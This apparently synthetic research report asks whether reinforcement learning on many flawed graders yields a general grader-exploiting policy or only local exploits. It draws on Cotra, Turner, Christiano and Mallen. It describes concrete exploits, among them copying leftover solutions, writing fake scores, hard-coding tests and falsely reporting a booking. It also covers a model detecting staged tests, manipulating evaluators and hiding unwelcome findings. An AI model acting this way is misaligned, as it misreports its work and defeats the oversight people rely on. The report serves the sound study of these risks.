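# Does Rewarding Many Separate Exploits Produce a General Grader-Exploiting Policy?

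## Rewards, exploits and the policies that fit them

Reward hacking is behavior that earns an AI system a high score without accomplishing what its developers wanted. The US standards agency NIST uses the term for "unintended solutions that provide a high reward". In an early case, a program learning to play a boat-racing video game circled through bonus items to collect points instead of following the track. Today's language models exploit flawed scoring in programming tasks and in conversations with users.

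Researchers disagree about what a model learns from training on many flawed scoring schemes. It may learn a separate trick for each flaw, or it may learn a general policy of working out what will score well on any task and doing that. A model with the general policy would also exploit flaws it had never encountered in training.

### How reinforcement learning changes a model

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a large collection of documents, then train it further with reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people at AI labs and their suppliers for the research organization Epoch AI, describe this second stage as a loop in which the model receives a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code or searching documents. The model attempts the task and receives a score, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's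 weights to make whatever produced the high-scoring attempts more likely.

Under algorithms such as GRPO, the model attempts the same task many times, and the update favors the attempts that scored above the rest. When every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from the task. Training also cannot strengthen an exploit until the model has stumbled on it at least once. For this reason, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, expect that many current models finish training without learning some exploits that would have been rewarded.

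A policy is a trained model's mapping from situations to actions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) write it as a function π that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and they write J(π) for the average total reward it earns. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, including any tool output, and the action is what the model writes or does next. Reinforcement learning tends to move the model toward policies with a higher J(π).

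In this report, an environment is one kind of training task together with the grader that scores it, though some developers use the word only for the software in which the model acts. The grader is whatever turns the model's output into a reward. For code, it is often a suite of tests. It can also be a person, or a reward model, which is a network trained on people's choices to predict which answers they prefer. An AI judge is a separate language model prompted to score the output. OpenAI offers such "model graders" to customers who train its models.

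### Why graders have flaws

A grader rewards what it can measure, which is seldom exactly what the developer wants. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives the usual examples: user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, and passing tests as a proxy for working code.

A proxy reward can rank two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues imagine a house with three rooms that matter equally to the owner, who rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. A robot that cleans the attic scores 1, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0, although it has done twice as much of what the owner cares about. They call two reward functions hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other (J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)). They proved that when the comparison covers every probabilistic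 policy, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. So for nearly any imperfect grader, some change of policy raises the grader's score while lowering the true reward, though training may not find it.

Researchers can measure how often real graders reward wrong work, at least for code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software bugs, and had a language model write patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each patch that passed alongside the reference fix. On 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference. A stronger attacking model raised the figure to 57.8%, so the rate depends on both the tests and the attacker.

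Rajan also checked 873 attempts that developers had kept because they passed their tests, and had then used to train an open coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code gave a different answer from the reference on a case that the task description covers. An AI reviewer judged about a third of these (6.9% of the total) to be wrong fixes and most of the others to be harmless differences. No person checked the reviewer's labels, but the order of magnitude is probably right, since a second AI reviewer put the share of wrong fixes somewhat higher.

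Flaws also turn up in unexpected places. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the increasing use of goblin metaphors by the company's models to small incentives in training. According to Rogero's summary, a reward model for a "Nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures.

An exploit is a behavior that scores well without doing the intended task, because the grader is flawed. Reward hacking is scoring well through exploits. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, defines it in much the same way, and found substantially more of it in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, than in its sibling DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. Both terms describe only what a model does, not why it does it.

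### Five flawed environments

A developer might train one model on many environments at once. Most of the graders are accurate, but five each have a different flaw.

| Task | Grader | Flaw | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Tests | The tests cover only some of the cases that matter | Write code that works only in those cases |
| Adding features to a program | Tests | A finished solution is still among the files | Copy it |
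| Analyzing data | A script that reads a score file | The model can edit the file | Write in a high score |
| Answering factual questions | An AI judge | Confident prose outscores accurate but hedged prose | Leave out the doubts |
| Giving advice | A reward model | Agreement with the user raises the score | Agree |

The example is invented, but the flaws have counterparts in real training and in experiments. Rajan's audit covers the incomplete tests. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training a model across mixed tasks, records that models earned reward from reference solutions left in their environments and that the developers then removed those copies. The editable score file is the least realistic of the five flaws. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the experimenters gave a model write access to its own evaluator because this makes reward hacking easy to observe, but cautioned that production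 systems do not typically work this way.

In prose tasks, *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes human raters who often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over an accurate but heavily hedged one, and reward models then learn this preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that raters favor answers matching the user's beliefs and that AI judges favor long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length-related bias in every reward model it tested. Attempts to correct this bias can overshoot, as some models whose makers had curated the data against wordiness scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

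### Three policies with the same score

Suppose that training goes on until the model gets the highest available score everywhere. At least three quite different policies would fit that record.

One policy that fits the rewards is a list of local exploits, each triggered by features of a familiar situation, with no reference to graders in general. The model copies a leftover solution when it sees one and agrees with a user who states an opinion. In the accurately graded environments it has ordinary working habits, also learned piece by piece. Mallen and Shlegeris use "kludge" for a collection of separate motivations or habits that together score well.

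Another policy that fits the rewards is the intended behavior with a list of exceptions. The model is generally disposed to do the task the developer meant, with five exceptions for cases where this would reduce its reward. Mallen and Shlegeris also allow for such a mixture, in which unintended motivations fill the gaps left by the intended ones.

The third policy is a single rule: do whatever this grader will score highly. The rule leads to honest work in an accurately graded environment, where honest work scores highly, and to the exploit in the other five.

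Working honestly in every environment is not one of these three policies because it scores lower. Suppose there are twenty environments, each with a top score of 1, and honest work earns 1 in the fifteen with accurate graders but averages only 0.6 in the five with flawed ones. Working honestly everywhere then averages 0.9, while each of the three policies averages 1. This gap favors the three policies, but training may not produce any of them. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and a model that never finds the exploits may keep working honestly.

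There is no reward gap between the three policies, because the reward depends on the output and their outputs in training can be identical. Even outputs that visibly differ may get the same score. In *SimHack* (2026), a study of programming problems with deliberate loopholes, the reward is 0.5 if the code compiles plus 3 if it passes either the real tests or a weaker check that the model can exploit. A correct program and a successful exploit both earn 3.5. The experimenters could tell them apart only because they recorded the results of the real tests separately.

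*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes this point. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both make the same policies optimal under every condition that occurs in training. Accurate labels do not remove the ambiguity, because a model could learn either to give the correct label or to predict the label the human engineer would give, and the two labels are the same whenever the engineer is right.

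What settles a tie, if reward does not? Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, worked out a simple case. They treat a model as a mixture of fixed policies with weights wᵢ, where policy i earns average reward rᵢ and the mixture earns J. Training raises J by gradient ascent on the parameters behind the weights (a softmax, which turns any set of numbers into shares that sum to 1). Every policy that falls short of the best reward r\* fades out. For two policies i and j that both earn r\*, the ratio of their weights changes as

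d/dt ln(wᵢ/wⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)(r\* − J).

While the mixture still earns less than the best reward, the right-hand side is positive whenever policy i starts ahead, so its lead grows even though both policies earn the same reward. Real models are not mixtures of fixed policies, so the formula is only a guide to what can happen. Still, it shows how something other than reward, such as the model's earlier tendencies, can determine which of several policies with equal reward survives.

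The same researchers showed that this choice can greatly affect a model's behavior. They taught a small model to imitate two invented characters who answer the same multiple-choice questions. Alice answers correctly when the question is labeled "A" and refuses when it is labeled "B"; Bob does the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on A and fell from 0.40 to zero on B. The model could still answer the B questions, which were identical to the A questions apart from the label. It refused them because the policy that scored best on A, Alice's, also refuses on B. The researchers had built both characters in, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often training does it by itself.

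### A sixth flaw

Suppose we add an environment the model has never seen, where the task is to book a flight that is sold out. The grader reads only the model's final report and doesn't check whether a booking exists.

Under the intended behavior with exceptions, the model looks for the flight, fails, reports the failure and gets a low score. Under the single rule, it reports that it booked the flight. The list of local exploits contains nothing about flights or final reports, so a model following it falls back on habits from whichever situation seems most similar. It probably tries to book the flight and then describes what happened.

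That last prediction is less certain than the other two. The habit of writing confident prose might extend to reports about the model's own work, and then the list of local exploits would produce the same false report as the single rule. An exploit in a new environment is therefore evidence for a general policy only to the extent that the new flaw differs from the flaws in training. If the grader did check the booking, the single rule would again produce the intended behavior.

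### General behavior and motive

People often confuse how general a model's grader exploitation is with whether beliefs about reward drive it. The exploitation is general to the extent that the model exploits flaws in environments unlike those it trained on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The test is whether the model would act differently if it held a different belief about the grader.

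High reward alone does not show that a model has learned a general policy of exploiting graders. The boat in the racing game scored well with no concept of a score. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay with a mathematical model of how reward-seeking might emerge, describes the extreme case of a model that has memorized a look-up table of good actions for every training environment.

A policy's generality is also separate from its motive. A model might reason about graders only in programming tasks, where it has encountered many of them, and rely on plain habits in conversation. Højmark and colleagues accordingly treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. A broad habit of making work look finished could also exploit many graders, old and new, without any belief about them. The single rule in the example is both general and belief-driven, so each property needs its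 own evidence. Reward-seeking also does not imply reward hacking, since a reward-seeking model with an accurate grader does the intended task.

Scores don't distinguish between policies that fit the training equally well, so several researchers appeal to simplicity and expect the more compact policy. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), for example, Mallen treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis partly because it is a simple goal.

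## The case for one general rule

Several researchers expect varied training to produce a general grader-exploiting policy. Their reasons differ, but they fit together into one argument:

1. Training on many environments rewards many distinct exploits.
2. One rule, "do whatever this grader will score highly", yields all of those exploits, and it also yields honest work wherever the grader is accurate.
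3. A policy made of local exploits needs another entry for every new exploit.
4. When several policies fit the rewards equally well, training favors the more compact one.
5. So once training has rewarded enough different exploits, we should expect it to produce the rule.

A model can follow the general rule only if it can tell what a grader will score highly. If it can't see that a test suite skips half the cases, for example, the rule won't help it exploit the gap. The argument therefore applies mainly to capable models.

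### Exploits in real environments

The premise that training rewards many exploits is the easiest to check. *Maco-RL* reports that in one early training run on mixed tasks, the model copied leftover reference solutions in 12.33% of all attempts in a coding environment called CodeWorld. Copying made up 42.84% of the attempts that earned a positive reward, so the algorithm was strengthening it almost as often as real work. Models found the solutions in build folders, packaged archives and software caches, and in bug-fixing tasks they looked up the fix in the project's version history. The same project had a quite different flaw in an AI judge, whose leniency toward invalid tool calls contributed to repeated collapses in reward until the developers tightened the checks.

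In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) searched for exploits on a larger scale. They took 1,860 command-line tasks from five public benchmarks and told models to pass each task's check without solving the task as intended. They confirmed exploits in 331 tasks and sorted the 3,632 successful attempts into eleven overlapping categories. By far the most common was code that passes the tests but contains no real logic. Other attempts fabricated the expected output, read the answer key, manipulated timers or replaced system programs. The exploits were specific to individual tasks rather than to the software that runs all the tests, so no single repair would remove them. Because the models were told to cheat, the figures indicate how many exploits a training run could reward, which may be far more than a model would find unprompted.

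It is harder to say how many *distinct* exploits these are. A list of local exploits might need 331 entries, one per task, or only eleven, one per category. "Write code that only looks like a solution" is a fairly general habit, and a model can follow it without thinking about graders. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how exploits become "portable" in this way, as optimization repeatedly finds features that are easy for the grader to reward and easy for the model to produce more of. Such habits are broader than a local trick but narrower than the single rule, and the more exploits each habit covers, the shorter the list becomes.

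### An illustration in bits

The description length of a policy is the number of bits needed to write it down in a chosen language. Nobody has measured it for these policies, so the figures below are invented to illustrate the argument.

Suppose that a local exploit costs 200 bits, which cover both the situation that triggers it and the behavior itself. The single rule costs 3,000 bits for the concept of a grader and a method of working out what one will reward, plus 50 bits per flawed environment for details the model can't work out on the spot. Honest work in the accurately graded environments costs the same under both policies, so we can leave it out. With n exploits, the list takes 200n bits and the rule takes 3,000 + 50n. The two are equal when

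n = 3,000 / (200 − 50) = 20.

The rule becomes shorter than the list once there are more than 20 exploits, but this break-even point changes a lot under other equally reasonable assumptions.

| Assumption | Fixed cost of the rule | Cost of the rule per environment | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3,000 bits | 50 bits | 20 exploits |
| The model must store the skill for each exploit anyway | 3,000 bits | 180 bits | 150 exploits |
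| Pretraining already supplied the concept of a grader | 300 bits | 50 bits | 2 exploits |
| Both of these changes | 300 bits | 180 bits | 15 exploits |

The second row reflects the information needed to carry out an exploit, which a general aim of scoring highly does not supply. Writing a false result into a score file requires information about the file's format, whether a local habit or a general rule prompts the attempt. If that information takes up most of the 200 bits, the rule saves only the 20 bits that describe when to use the exploit. The third row reflects the text that language models are trained on before reinforcement learning, which includes a great deal about tests, examiners and reward functions. Reinforcement learning may therefore only need to connect an existing concept to the model's choices.

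Whether a general rule becomes the shorter policy depends mainly on the saving per exploit, which is the length that one more local exploit would add to the policy minus the length needed to extend the rule to one more environment. The rule's fixed length matters less, because it is added only once and any positive saving offsets it given enough exploits. If the saving is zero, the rule never becomes the shorter policy, however many exploits training rewards. The saving is large when a model can derive an exploit on the spot from a general understanding of graders, and small when it has to learn each exploit separately.

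With the counts from *Terminal Wrench*, whether the rule or the list is shorter depends on how many entries the list needs. A list of 331 entries takes 66,200 bits, while the rule takes 19,550 in the starting case. If the model must store each skill anyway, the rule takes 62,580 bits, only about 5% less than the list. If eleven entries are enough, the list takes 2,200 bits, while the rule takes 3,550 in the starting case.

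Even a clear difference in length matters only to the extent that training favors short policies, and researchers mean several different things by "short".

### Doing what was intended, or what gets treated as intended

The idea that varied tasks favor a compressed, general policy predates today's language models. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) used it to explain why training might produce a model that itself searches for good actions. The paper assumes that training has a fixed amount P of optimization available. Building a model that can apply an amount x of its own search to any task uses f(x) of it. The rest is divided among N tasks to tune the model's behavior on each one separately, so each task receives (P − f(x))/N. As N grows, each task gets less tuning, but the model can still use its own search on all of them. The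 division by N assumes that every task needs a completely different policy. If tasks overlap, tuning for one also helps with others, so training favors search less strongly.

That argument favors a model that searches, but it doesn't establish what the model searches for. A model that searched for whatever the developer wanted would be just as compressed. The case for a general grader-exploiting policy needs a further reason why the target should be the grader's score.

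The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave two such reasons in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. He considers an AI that learns to answer questions from examples that people have labeled. It could learn to report honestly what it knows, or it could "game the loss function" by learning to predict what the people would say. One reason to expect prediction is that people make predictable errors, and a model that reproduces those errors fits the training data better than an honest one. The other is that a model that already has to predict people for its main task can reuse that machinery to predict their answers, whereas it may need new machinery to translate its own knowledge into words.

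*Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, an earlier post by Christiano, gives illustrative numbers for the second reason. Both policies need the same model of the world, which might take a trillion bits. That model includes people and the training process, so predicting the labels requires only a pointer to the answers that go into the training set, which Christiano puts at 1,000 bits. Honest answering requires rules that connect the model's internal representation to the meanings of words, which he puts at 10,000 bits.

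If the same proportions held for reward hacking, intended behavior would take 9,000 more bits to specify than the single rule even before any exceptions were added, and each exception would widen the gap. The number of exploits would then matter only when comparing the single rule with a list of local exploits, which needs neither general concept. But the proportions may well be different for reward hacking, because Christiano's example depends on a difficult translation from an alien representation into language. A language model trained on millions of requests and replies may already have a usable concept of what a user wants, and then the intended behavior could take as few bits to specify as the rule.

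In *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, Holden Karnofsky draws on a couple of conversations with Christiano to extend the idea from answering questions to behavior in general. Labeling errors directly favor a policy of scoring well over the intended one. Even with perfect labels, Karnofsky sees no particular reason for training to disfavor the policy of scoring well, because "do that which gets treated as intended behavior" seems, if anything, simpler than "do that which was intended". Karnofsky presents this as a vague intuition, without a derivation. It is not obviously right, since what gets treated as intended depends on both what was intended and how people check it.

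### The training game

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra argues mainly from reward and hardly at all from simplicity. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide variety of tasks, with rewards based largely on human judgments. Cotra assumes that Alex can plan creatively, knows it is a machine learning model in training, and understands in detail how its evaluators think.

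Cotra argues that such a model will learn to play the training game, which means knowingly doing whatever scores well in training, regardless of what the developers intended. People make systematic errors when they evaluate answers, so honesty sometimes reduces reward. In one of the essay's examples, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovers that the Earth goes around the Sun, it gets more reward by hiding or softening the discovery than by announcing it. Magma's engineers presumably also have false beliefs that they don't recognize, and they will reward Alex for agreeing with those beliefs.

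According to Cotra, straightforward honesty can earn as much reward as the training game only if training contains *no* situation in which Alex could realize that dishonesty would earn more. If there are a few, the highest-scoring strategy is to play along and watch for them. In the twenty environments described earlier, honest work averaged 0.9 and exploitation averaged 1 when five graders were flawed. If only one grader is flawed and honest work earns 0.6 on it, the honest average is 0.98, still below 1. However, a gap of 0.02 exerts much less pressure than a gap of 0.1, and a model could close it completely by learning one local exception. A few exploitable situations are therefore enough to make pure honesty suboptimal, but not to make the general rule the best available policy.

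Cotra expects that when developers fix the flaws they find, the model will look for other ways to exploit its grading. If Magma hires more thoughtful evaluators, the best strategy shifts to influencing those evaluators. If Magma stages tempting opportunities to cheat and penalizes Alex for taking them, Alex benefits from estimating whether an opportunity is staged. If Magma discovers a deception later and lowers the reward, Alex learns to maximize the final recorded reward, after all revisions. The *Appendices* add a case that staged tests could not cover. Alex might find a security hole by using knowledge of computer hardware that no human has, and could then be fairly confident that nobody had planted it.

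This reasoning also suggests a way to tell the policies apart. When developers repair a flaw, a model that has learned separate exploits loses one and has to find another by chance, while a model that follows the general rule starts looking for what the repaired grader rewards. Both would eventually exploit a new flaw if training continued, but the model with the general rule should find it sooner, and its attempts should depend on what it knows about the repair.

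Cotra also considers whether honesty might come more naturally to a model than deception, as it does to most people. Cotra concedes that this might be enough to keep a model honest if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but expects the difference to be substantial. Another suggestion is that a model punished for clumsy tricks early in training would keep an aversion to tricks in general, like a child who learns not to steal. Cotra replies that Alex, unlike a young child, has already read a great deal about rewards when reinforcement learning begins, and may start maximizing them almost immediately. To change Cotra's mind, researchers would have to repeatedly and correctly predict cases in which training fails to produce the behavior it rewards, such as a model that can recognize red and is rewarded for approaching red objects but goes to purple ones.

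### What reward explains and what simplicity explains

Cotra's argument favors the general rule over honest work, because honest work earns less reward in flawed environments. It doesn't favor the rule over a complete list of local exploits, which earns exactly as much reward. The argument against the list is instead that the rule is simpler. If developers repaired every flaw, honest work would also earn as much as the training game. Cotra still thinks the training game more likely in that case, but defers the defense of this claim.

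An appeal to simplicity applies exactly when policies earn the same score. It could favor the general rule over a list of separate exploits if there are enough exploits and the rule removes enough complexity for each one. If Karnofsky's intuition is correct, it could favor the rule over the intended behavior even when every grader is accurate. But it depends on a disputed claim about training, while Cotra's argument needs only the uncontroversial claim that reinforcement learning tends to raise reward.

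### What happens in a new environment

The general rule and the list of exploits score equally well only once the list is complete. While training is still introducing new environments, the list is incomplete, so a model that relies on it scores lower in each new environment than a model that can work out what the grader rewards. Mallen and Shlegeris base an argument on this, which could be called the argument from novelty.

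Suppose a model has no habit that fits the sold-out flight task but has learned enough about the grader to predict that a report of success would score highly. In some attempts, a general inclination to do what scores well prevails, and the model falsely reports a booking. In others, it reports that it failed. The false reports score higher, so the training algorithm strengthens whatever produced them, including both the general inclination and anything specific to the task, such as a habit of reporting flights as booked.

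The next new environment requires a different specific habit but uses the same general inclination. As a crude illustration, suppose a hundred new flawed environments each strengthen a different habit by one unit and the general inclination by one unit. Each habit then has a strength of 1, and the inclination has a strength of 100. The inclination becomes stronger because it is useful, and therefore strengthened, more often, so the argument does not rely on description length.

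Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to how language models learn from text. Training on a passage makes a model more likely to reproduce it, but also strengthens general patterns, such as grammar, that help predict it. Those patterns help predict many other passages too, so training strengthens them more overall than the memory of any single passage. General patterns make up much of what a language model learns, and they become more general as models get larger. Cotra's *Appendices* argue similarly that in reinforcement learning on a very varied set of tasks with many trick cases, a model is less likely to manage with memorized rules of thumb. Working out how to maximize reward in the current episode is more effective, and the advantage grows with the share of situations unlike anything the model has seen.

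The comparison with pretraining is limited because pretraining covers an enormous range of text, much of which the model sees only a few times, while a reinforcement learning run may repeat the same environments often enough for specific habits to form. Once a habit earns the top score on every attempt, the model learns nothing further from that task. The general inclination therefore has to strengthen early in each environment, before a habit takes over. It also doesn't strengthen when the model finds an exploit by accident, without recognizing what would score well.

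A model's reasoning may be part of what carries over. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, a report on experiments with GPT-3.5 Turbo, discusses the hypothesis that capable models trained for high reward in varied environments could become "general reward hackers", which exploit graders in both familiar and unfamiliar situations. The report suggests that some kinds of reasoning, such as thinking about how an evaluator will judge the answer, help with reward hacking in many environments. Rewarding an exploit that followed from such reasoning makes the reasoning more likely elsewhere too. After training on flawed tasks, the model did reason more often about how it would be evaluated. In later experiments with larger models, *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* found that exploitation learned in varied coding environments spread to new environments with a different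 structure.

### How far its proponents take the argument

Mallen and Shlegeris themselves see a plausible way the argument could fail. A developer might train on thousands of tasks but use only a handful of kinds of reward, such as test cases and one fixed reward model. A model could then earn the maximum reward with one motivation per kind, such as "pass the tests" and "please the reward model". In the bit illustration, the list would then have one exploit for each kind of grader, perhaps five in all, and would be shorter than the rule unless pretraining had made the rule take very few bits.

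Their argument also applies to motivations other than reward-seeking, because novelty favors any motivation that leads to high scores across many environments. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* groups reward-seeking with several similar motivations under the name "fitness-seeking". One of these is wanting to be deployed, whether or not this maximizes reward in training. These motivations lead to much the same exploits in ordinary training, so the argument supports all of them about equally.

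In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), Mallen describes the misbehavior of today's models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to fitness-seeking. The post cites models that routinely write answers to test cases directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems with their work. Mallen acknowledges in another post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that observations like these can't settle whether a model is a reward-seeker or a kludge, because both could behave the same way. They would differ if a new and very different way of scoring well became available, because a competent reward-seeker would look for it and a kludge probably would not.

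A model could also learn both a general rule and a set of local exploits. Mallen and Shlegeris note that context-specific habits are faster than reasoning about reward from scratch, and that a model with a general motivation could still rely on them in familiar situations. Its behavior there would look like a list of local exploits, and the general rule would show only in situations the habits didn't cover.

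## The case for exploits that stay local

People who expect exploits to stay local start with what a single training step changes in the model, while those who expect one general rule mostly compare complete policies by how much reward they earn or how many bits it takes to write them down.

Alex Turner gave an influential version of this argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner holds that a trained model doesn't have to pursue reward or even represent it. Reward is a signal that the training algorithm uses to change the model, and the change depends on what the model was doing at the time.

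### What one reward strengthens

GRPO belongs to a family of algorithms called policy gradient methods, and Turner later limited the argument to this family. Leaving out some refinements, each update moves the model's weights θ in the direction

A · ∇θ log π(a | s),

where s is the situation, a is the action the model took, and A is the "advantage", which is the attempt's reward minus the average for that task. The gradient ∇θ log π(a | s) is the direction that most quickly makes the same action more likely in the same situation. Reward enters only through A, which sets the size and sign of the step. Nothing in the formula requires the policy π to represent reward, and the model never reads A.

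Suppose the model makes eight attempts in the environment where it has to add a feature to a program and a finished solution is still among the files. In two attempts, it lists the files, notices one that contains the requested function, copies it and passes the tests, which earns a reward of 1. In the other six, it writes its own code, which fails and earns 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the copying attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. The update makes listing the files, opening that one and copying it more likely in similar situations, and makes the failed code less likely.

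During the two successful attempts, the network probably represented the file's contents, the fact that they matched the request, and a plan to copy them. If the update strengthens those computations, the model learns to copy a finished solution when one is in view. The tests are not part of what triggers the copying, although the copying was rewarded because the solution passed them.

The result could be different if the model had first reasoned that the tests can't detect where code comes from. The update could then also strengthen that reasoning, which is useful in many other tasks, but only if it was more common in the attempts that scored well than in the others. If it appeared in all eight attempts, the increases and decreases in its probability would roughly cancel.

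Turner draws the same distinction with a person eating pizza. If the person was thinking about friends and a nearby shop, the pleasure strengthens those thoughts, but if they were thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, it strengthens a tendency to choose things for their reward. Turner considers the second case the most direct way for an agent to become a reward optimizer, but in 2022 saw no strong reason to expect it.

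Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. Because this isn't true in general, Turner corrected it in November 2022 to the claim that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This weaker claim doesn't specify which computations inside the network change, so the trigger described above is a plausible guess that doesn't follow from it.

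### Shards

Turner and Quintin Pope built a broader theory on this idea. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research center CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoc, describes human values as "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, which form through rewarding events. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. *Shard Theory*, an Alignment Forum entry, applies the idea to artificial networks as well. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits that implement it and makes similar inputs more likely to activate it again.

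In the sixth flaw, the sold-out flight, no shard responds to the fact that the grader never checks the booking. The shard for confident prose may activate because a report to a user resembles an answer to a question, and the shard for agreement may activate if the user has written that everything depends on this flight. But ordinary habits of describing what happened favor an honest report, so the outcome depends on which influences are stronger.

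Shard theory therefore allows for a false report about the flight. It suggests that rewording the request to resemble a training task should change the model's behavior considerably, while telling the model that someone will check the airline's records should matter less. For a model that follows the single rule, being told about the check should matter more than the wording.

How broadly a shard applies depends partly on the concepts the network already has. Turner gives the example of someone who already runs from wolves and is then frightened by a bear. They may learn to run from large furry animals in general, because they already have that concept. A pretrained language model has many broad concepts, so its shards could be broad too. For example, a single shard for making work look finished might lead to an incomplete bug fix, a made-up score and a false booking.

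Turner also anticipated something close to the argument from novelty, in which many tasks at once strengthen thoughts about reward. Turner replies that training on many tasks selects equally hard for agents that do the rewarded activities, and that a motivation to get reward is only one value that would lead to those activities. This is a good reason to doubt that training must produce reward-seeking, but it is a weaker defense of local exploits, because every environment would also strengthen a general motivation such as "finish the task."

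### Does selecting for reward produce reward-seeking?

Turner argues that training can select policies for high reward without producing policies that aim at reward. Otherwise, by the same reasoning, evolution's selection for genetic fitness should have produced animals that aim at genetic fitness, and it did not. Selection for reward also selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally supports seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

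Paul Christiano, commenting on the essay, agreed that gradient descent won't find optimal policies but was skeptical of the rest. Completing the task and getting reward differ unless the grader is perfect. A model that understands the world well and chooses actions it expects to be rewarded will therefore tend to outperform one that tries to complete the task, and Christiano usually expects gradient descent to favor the first model over time.

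Like Cotra's argument, this one favors the general rule over honest work but not over a complete set of local exploits. Christiano similarly conceded, in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, that optimizing reward doesn't do much better than "various soups of heuristics", so we can't strongly predict from reward alone which one training will favor.

Ngo thought that Turner had a real insight but stated it far too strongly, since a sufficiently intelligent model will know what reward is. Ngo had a different reason to doubt that reward becomes a model's goal. A model reads text during an episode but doesn't observe its reward, and things it can observe are easier to learn as goals, just as people care about their children more readily than about their genes. Christiano thought this was a poor comparison, because a model can understand reward during training, while humans didn't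 know about genes as they evolved.

Ngo's point is weaker when the model can see part of the grader. If the test suite is in the working folder, the goal "pass these tests" refers to something the model can read. But that goal is still much narrower than scoring well with any grader.

John Wentworth raised another objection when Turner described how one might train an AI to care about diamonds by rewarding it for approaching them. He argued that the intended shard has to include the concept of a diamond and also specify what to do about diamonds. People make systematic errors when they assign rewards, and any simple pattern in those errors can produce a simple unintended shard, which the AI can learn without modeling the whole labeling process.

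In the running example, "leave out the doubts" is a simple pattern that the AI judge rewards more than accuracy. Wentworth's objection is therefore a good reason to expect exploits, but the model can learn this exploit without any concept of a grader. Wentworth also suggested that the shards that best match the reward could grow exponentially and crowd out the rest. This would help the single rule if all shards competed everywhere. But a shard that is active only when a user states an opinion can match the reward perfectly in those cases, and the single rule then has no advantage over it.

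### Turner's later view

The 2022 essay mentioned that pretraining might matter, but Turner had not yet analyzed how. In December 2025 Turner withdrew the essay's argument that a model can't form a primary goal of seeking reward early in training because it hasn't yet learned about reward. Language models learn about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning can strengthen shards that seek it. They may also have learned a stereotype that smart AIs seek reward, and act on it. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

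Turner's prediction covers only a narrow kind of behavior. To prove it wrong, a model would have to choose a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied contexts, after ordinary training, and try to influence the signal itself. Hard-coding test answers doesn't count. Commenting on OpenAI's reward-hacking experiments under the name TurnTrout, Turner said that the model optimizes for things like passing the tests and did not start out with reward as its goal.

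A model could therefore follow the single rule, exploiting every grader it met, familiar or not, without contradicting Turner's prediction, as long as it left the reward signal alone. Turner has also become less committed to working out which shards will form, and expects the most important AIs to be language models with tools rather than networks that are agents in themselves.

Since pretrained models already know about reward, the case for local exploits now depends more on how training proceeds.

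### Exploits the model never tries

Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning reaches an optimal policy, but only under conditions that real training doesn't meet, such as trying every action often enough. Turner points out that if learning worked this way, it could make anyone a drug addict. In practice, people can avoid addiction by never trying the drug.

The same applies to rare exploits. Suppose a model would try a certain exploit once in 100,000 attempts, and training includes 10,000 attempts at the task. The chance that the exploit occurs even once is

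1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 10%.

Graders can have far more flaws than training rewards the model for exploiting, and the model learns only the exploits that are rewarded. If the graders have a hundred flaws but training rewards only ten exploits, learning those ten separately may be enough, without a general policy. This assumes that the model finds exploits by accident. A model that already reasons about graders may try exploits on purpose and find many more.

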